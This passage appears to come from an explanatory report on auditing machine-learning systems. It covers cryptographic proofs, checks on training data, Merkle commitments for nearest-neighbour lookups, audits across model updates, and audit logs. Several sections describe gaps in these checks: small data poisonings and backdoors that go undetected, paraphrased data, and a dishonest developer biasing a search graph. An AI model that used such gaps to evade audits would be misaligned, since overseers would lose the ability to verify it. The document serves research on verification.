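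The cryptography worked as designed, but the certificate applied only to the audit cases. A proof that the company trained the model correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the company chooses the training data. Common statistical tests for differences between the training and audit data didn't detect the problem.

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is mostly a matter of order. The company commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only after that does the company prove its result on them. They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Let *t* be the permitted error rate, *n* the number of cases and δ a margin for chance. The model passes if its error rate on the test cases is at most *t* + δ, and the auditor may then conclude that its true error rate is at most *t* + 2δ. The chance of failing a model that meets the standard, or of passing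 one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ, is at most

2e^(−2*n*δ²).

With *t* = 5%, δ = 2% and 10,000 claims, this is about 0.0007. The insurer passes with up to 700 errors, and the auditor can be confident that the true error rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims.

The auditor can't reuse the claims, because the company has now seen them. Establishing the right answer for each of the 10,000 claims may well cost more than the cryptography. The result also holds only for the population the auditor drew the claims from, so a sample from one region is weak evidence about customers elsewhere.

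### Verifying the training data

Proving what data went into a model is harder, because repeating a long training run would take as much computation as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and proposed checks that need less computation. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the code and the weights it saved at intervals during training.

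One check prevents the developer from inventing a harmless dataset to fit the finished weights. The developer has to hash the training data and use the hash as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the records. Changing one character in the data then gives a completely different order, which no longer fits the saved weights.

Another check relies on a habit of neural networks, which do slightly better for a while on text they have just trained on. For a document *d*, Choi and colleagues measure

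memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*.

The network's ability to predict a document *d* should jump between the last weights saved before it trained on *d* and the first saved after. If many documents show no such jump, the developer probably skipped them. Checking 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computing power used for training. The auditor can then rerun any suspicious stretches of training to see whether they produce the saved weights.

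Testing for memorisation can't reveal documents that the developer never declared, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, and retraining reveals them only if the auditor picks the right stretch of training to repeat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions would get through, so their checks can't yet find backdoors. The 250 corrupted documents that Souly and colleagues used would be small enough to get through. The checks also don't suit reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until training is under way. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed verifying that a developer had not used a given dataset as an unsolved problem.

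Liu and Sharma (2026) have since made considerable progress on this problem in *Training Witnesses*. Their software writes a signed entry for every training step, with fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after the step. Each step must start from the weights the previous step ended with. The software also replays a random 1% of the steps. If *f* steps are false, the chance of replaying at least one is 1 − 0.99^*f*, or 63% for 100 false steps and 99.3% for 500. With the software running, training a language model with two billion parameters took at most 19% longer. A verifier who has the training data can check whether the developer used or left out a given text.

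This method can still miss undeclared data. In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. Replay would miss data confined to a single step 99% of the time. The fast version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computers, and they assume the developer can't forge or alter it. The fingerprints match exact text, so they wouldn't reveal paraphrases, which were enough to pass on the liking for dolphins in Gisler and colleagues' experiment.

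A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would remove the need to trust the disguised program, but it is slow. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports a method that takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 updates in Choi and colleagues' main experiment would take up to five hours for a network of that size, and Liu and Sharma's largest network is 200 times as large.

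*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the changes to a small set of added weights, with every batch drawn from a list of data the developer committed to in advance. That would suit a bank that fine-tunes a language model on its own loan files, though it leaves the original model's training unproved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the company commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for further calculations on the data and weights without seeing either.

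### Proving that a lookup is complete

Plain kNN with a fixed distance function has no training run to verify, but the bank still has to commit to its table, its value of *k* and its distance function. It can commit to the table with a Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single string, the root, remains. To show that record B is in a table of a million records, the bank reveals B and about 20 hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root.

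This proves that the five neighbours on a list are in the table, but not that they are the nearest five. The bank could leave out a nearby approval and list a more distant refusal. To rule this out, it would have to prove that no other record is closer, which means including the distance to every record in the proof. Qiu and colleagues consider this impractical for large collections. They and others instead prove that an approximate search, which examines only part of the table, was carried out correctly.

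One system groups similar records and searches only the groups closest to the query. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph that links similar records, so the search can move from one record to the next towards the query. A proof took 0.8 seconds to make and 0.04 seconds to check with a million records, and 2.0 seconds to make with 100 million. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026), the verifier checks part of the index against a signed root and repeats the search on that part.

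All of these methods prove that the company followed the agreed search, but that search can still miss the nearest record. With practical settings, Avramov and colleagues' search found the nearest record more than 90% of the time on every dataset. These methods also do not check whether the company built the graph properly. A dishonest bank could link its records so that the search seldom reaches certain approvals, and every proof would still be valid.

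An auditor with confidential access to the table can find such a fault by scanning all the records for each of a sample of past applications and comparing the results. A full scan of a few hundred thousand loans is so fast that the bank hardly needs an approximate search. The auditor can also recompute the root to confirm that the table is the one the bank committed to. This is an advantage of plain kNN, because a large network's training run is harder to check.

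Much of the advantage disappears when kNN runs on a neural network's embeddings. The company must then also commit to the network and prove that it computed the embedding correctly, a step that Qiu and colleagues leave to other methods. A commitment for the Howso Engine would have to include the deviations and feature weights that the engine estimates from the table.

### How long an audit result lasts

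Because kNN's stored examples are easy to edit, deletion is convenient, but an audit also goes out of date quickly. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework, any change to the committed files invalidates all earlier proofs, so a bank that adds the day's loans to its table every evening needs a new commitment each time. Qiu and colleagues' system also issues a commitment for each version, but it leaves open how customers learn which version is current. They suggest signed announcements or a public log. Without either, the bank could answer some customers from an old table.

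A new commitment identifies the new version but doesn't show that the audit's conclusions still apply to it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study when they do. Their auditor has the old model's answers to a sample of cases and knows the family of models the company may switch to, such as random forests. The auditor checks the gap between two groups' approval rates. A weak audit finds one model in the family with the same gap as the old model, within a tolerance ε, and a strong audit finds all such models. The result still holds after an update if the new model is among those the strong audit finds.

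An earlier approach required the new model to give the same answers on the audit cases, so the company could change almost nothing. Ajarra and Basu's condition is looser but protects less, because a new model can keep the same gap between the two groups while refusing different people or making more mistakes in both.

The number of cases an auditor needs depends on how varied the models in the family are. Ajarra and Basu measure this variety with the SP dimension, which reflects how many different ways the models can treat the two groups. Even a weak audit needs a number of cases at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε². They also prove that neither kind of audit is possible for a family that can produce every pattern of answers on arbitrarily large sets of cases.

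Nearest neighbours with *k* = 1 form such a family if the bank may change its table without limit, because the bank can produce any pattern of answers by storing the cases with the labels it wants. An auditor can still test each new version, but can't approve in advance whatever the bank stores later. An audit standard could limit how many records the bank may change between audits.

An auditor could use the voting margins to set the limit. Suppose *k* = 101 and the distance function stays fixed. Jia and colleagues' guarantee then means that ten changes to the table can't reverse any decision with a margin above 20. If 97% of the audit cases in each group had such margins, each group's approval rate on those cases can move by at most three percentage points, and the gap between the groups by at most six. The auditor can calculate these bounds from the original votes without running the new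 version. No similar count works for a neural network, because retraining on one new record can shift every weight.

### What the log has to contain

To use any of these methods on a past decision, an auditor has to know which version of the system made it. Developers' logging habits are not much help. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports on 85 open-source projects, all of which showed some concern for matters such as privacy or fairness. In a sample of 340 logging commands from these projects, 73.2% recorded no metric, only things like debugging messages, while 14.1% recorded training settings and 5.0% recorded performance.

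Some of the projects did calculate fairness measures without putting them in the log. One on credit risk saved them in a separate file. Of 22 practitioners whom Foalem and colleagues surveyed, 21 agreed that an auditable system should log fairness, but none said they recorded measures of whether similar individuals receive similar treatment. Foalem and colleagues recommend logging the following, among other things:

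- training settings and accuracy
- the share of each group in the data, and the model's results for each group
- how much each feature contributes to the predictions
- the settings of any privacy protection, such as the amount of added noise

These entries would help an auditor follow a model's behaviour over time, but replaying a decision requires more information. For the bank's kNN model, each decision needs an entry with the time, the applicant's data, the answer, the root of the table in use, and the versions of the distance function and the software. Each change to the table needs an entry with the old and new roots and the record affected. An auditor could then start from the March table, apply the logged changes in order and check that they lead to today's root. The law may require a log to contain much less than this.

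The log also has to be hard to rewrite. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training log in which each entry lists the step number, the documents used, the test results and a commitment to the new weights. A chain of hashes links the entries, so altering an old entry breaks the link to everything after it. The paper notes that such a log doesn't prove the company did the calculations correctly.

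The log also does not prove that the records were true when the company entered them. If a clerk stores a forged payslip as genuine, the log will preserve the forgery unchanged. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, so that an auditor can tell the data came from them and not from the company, but leave an efficient method for this to future work.
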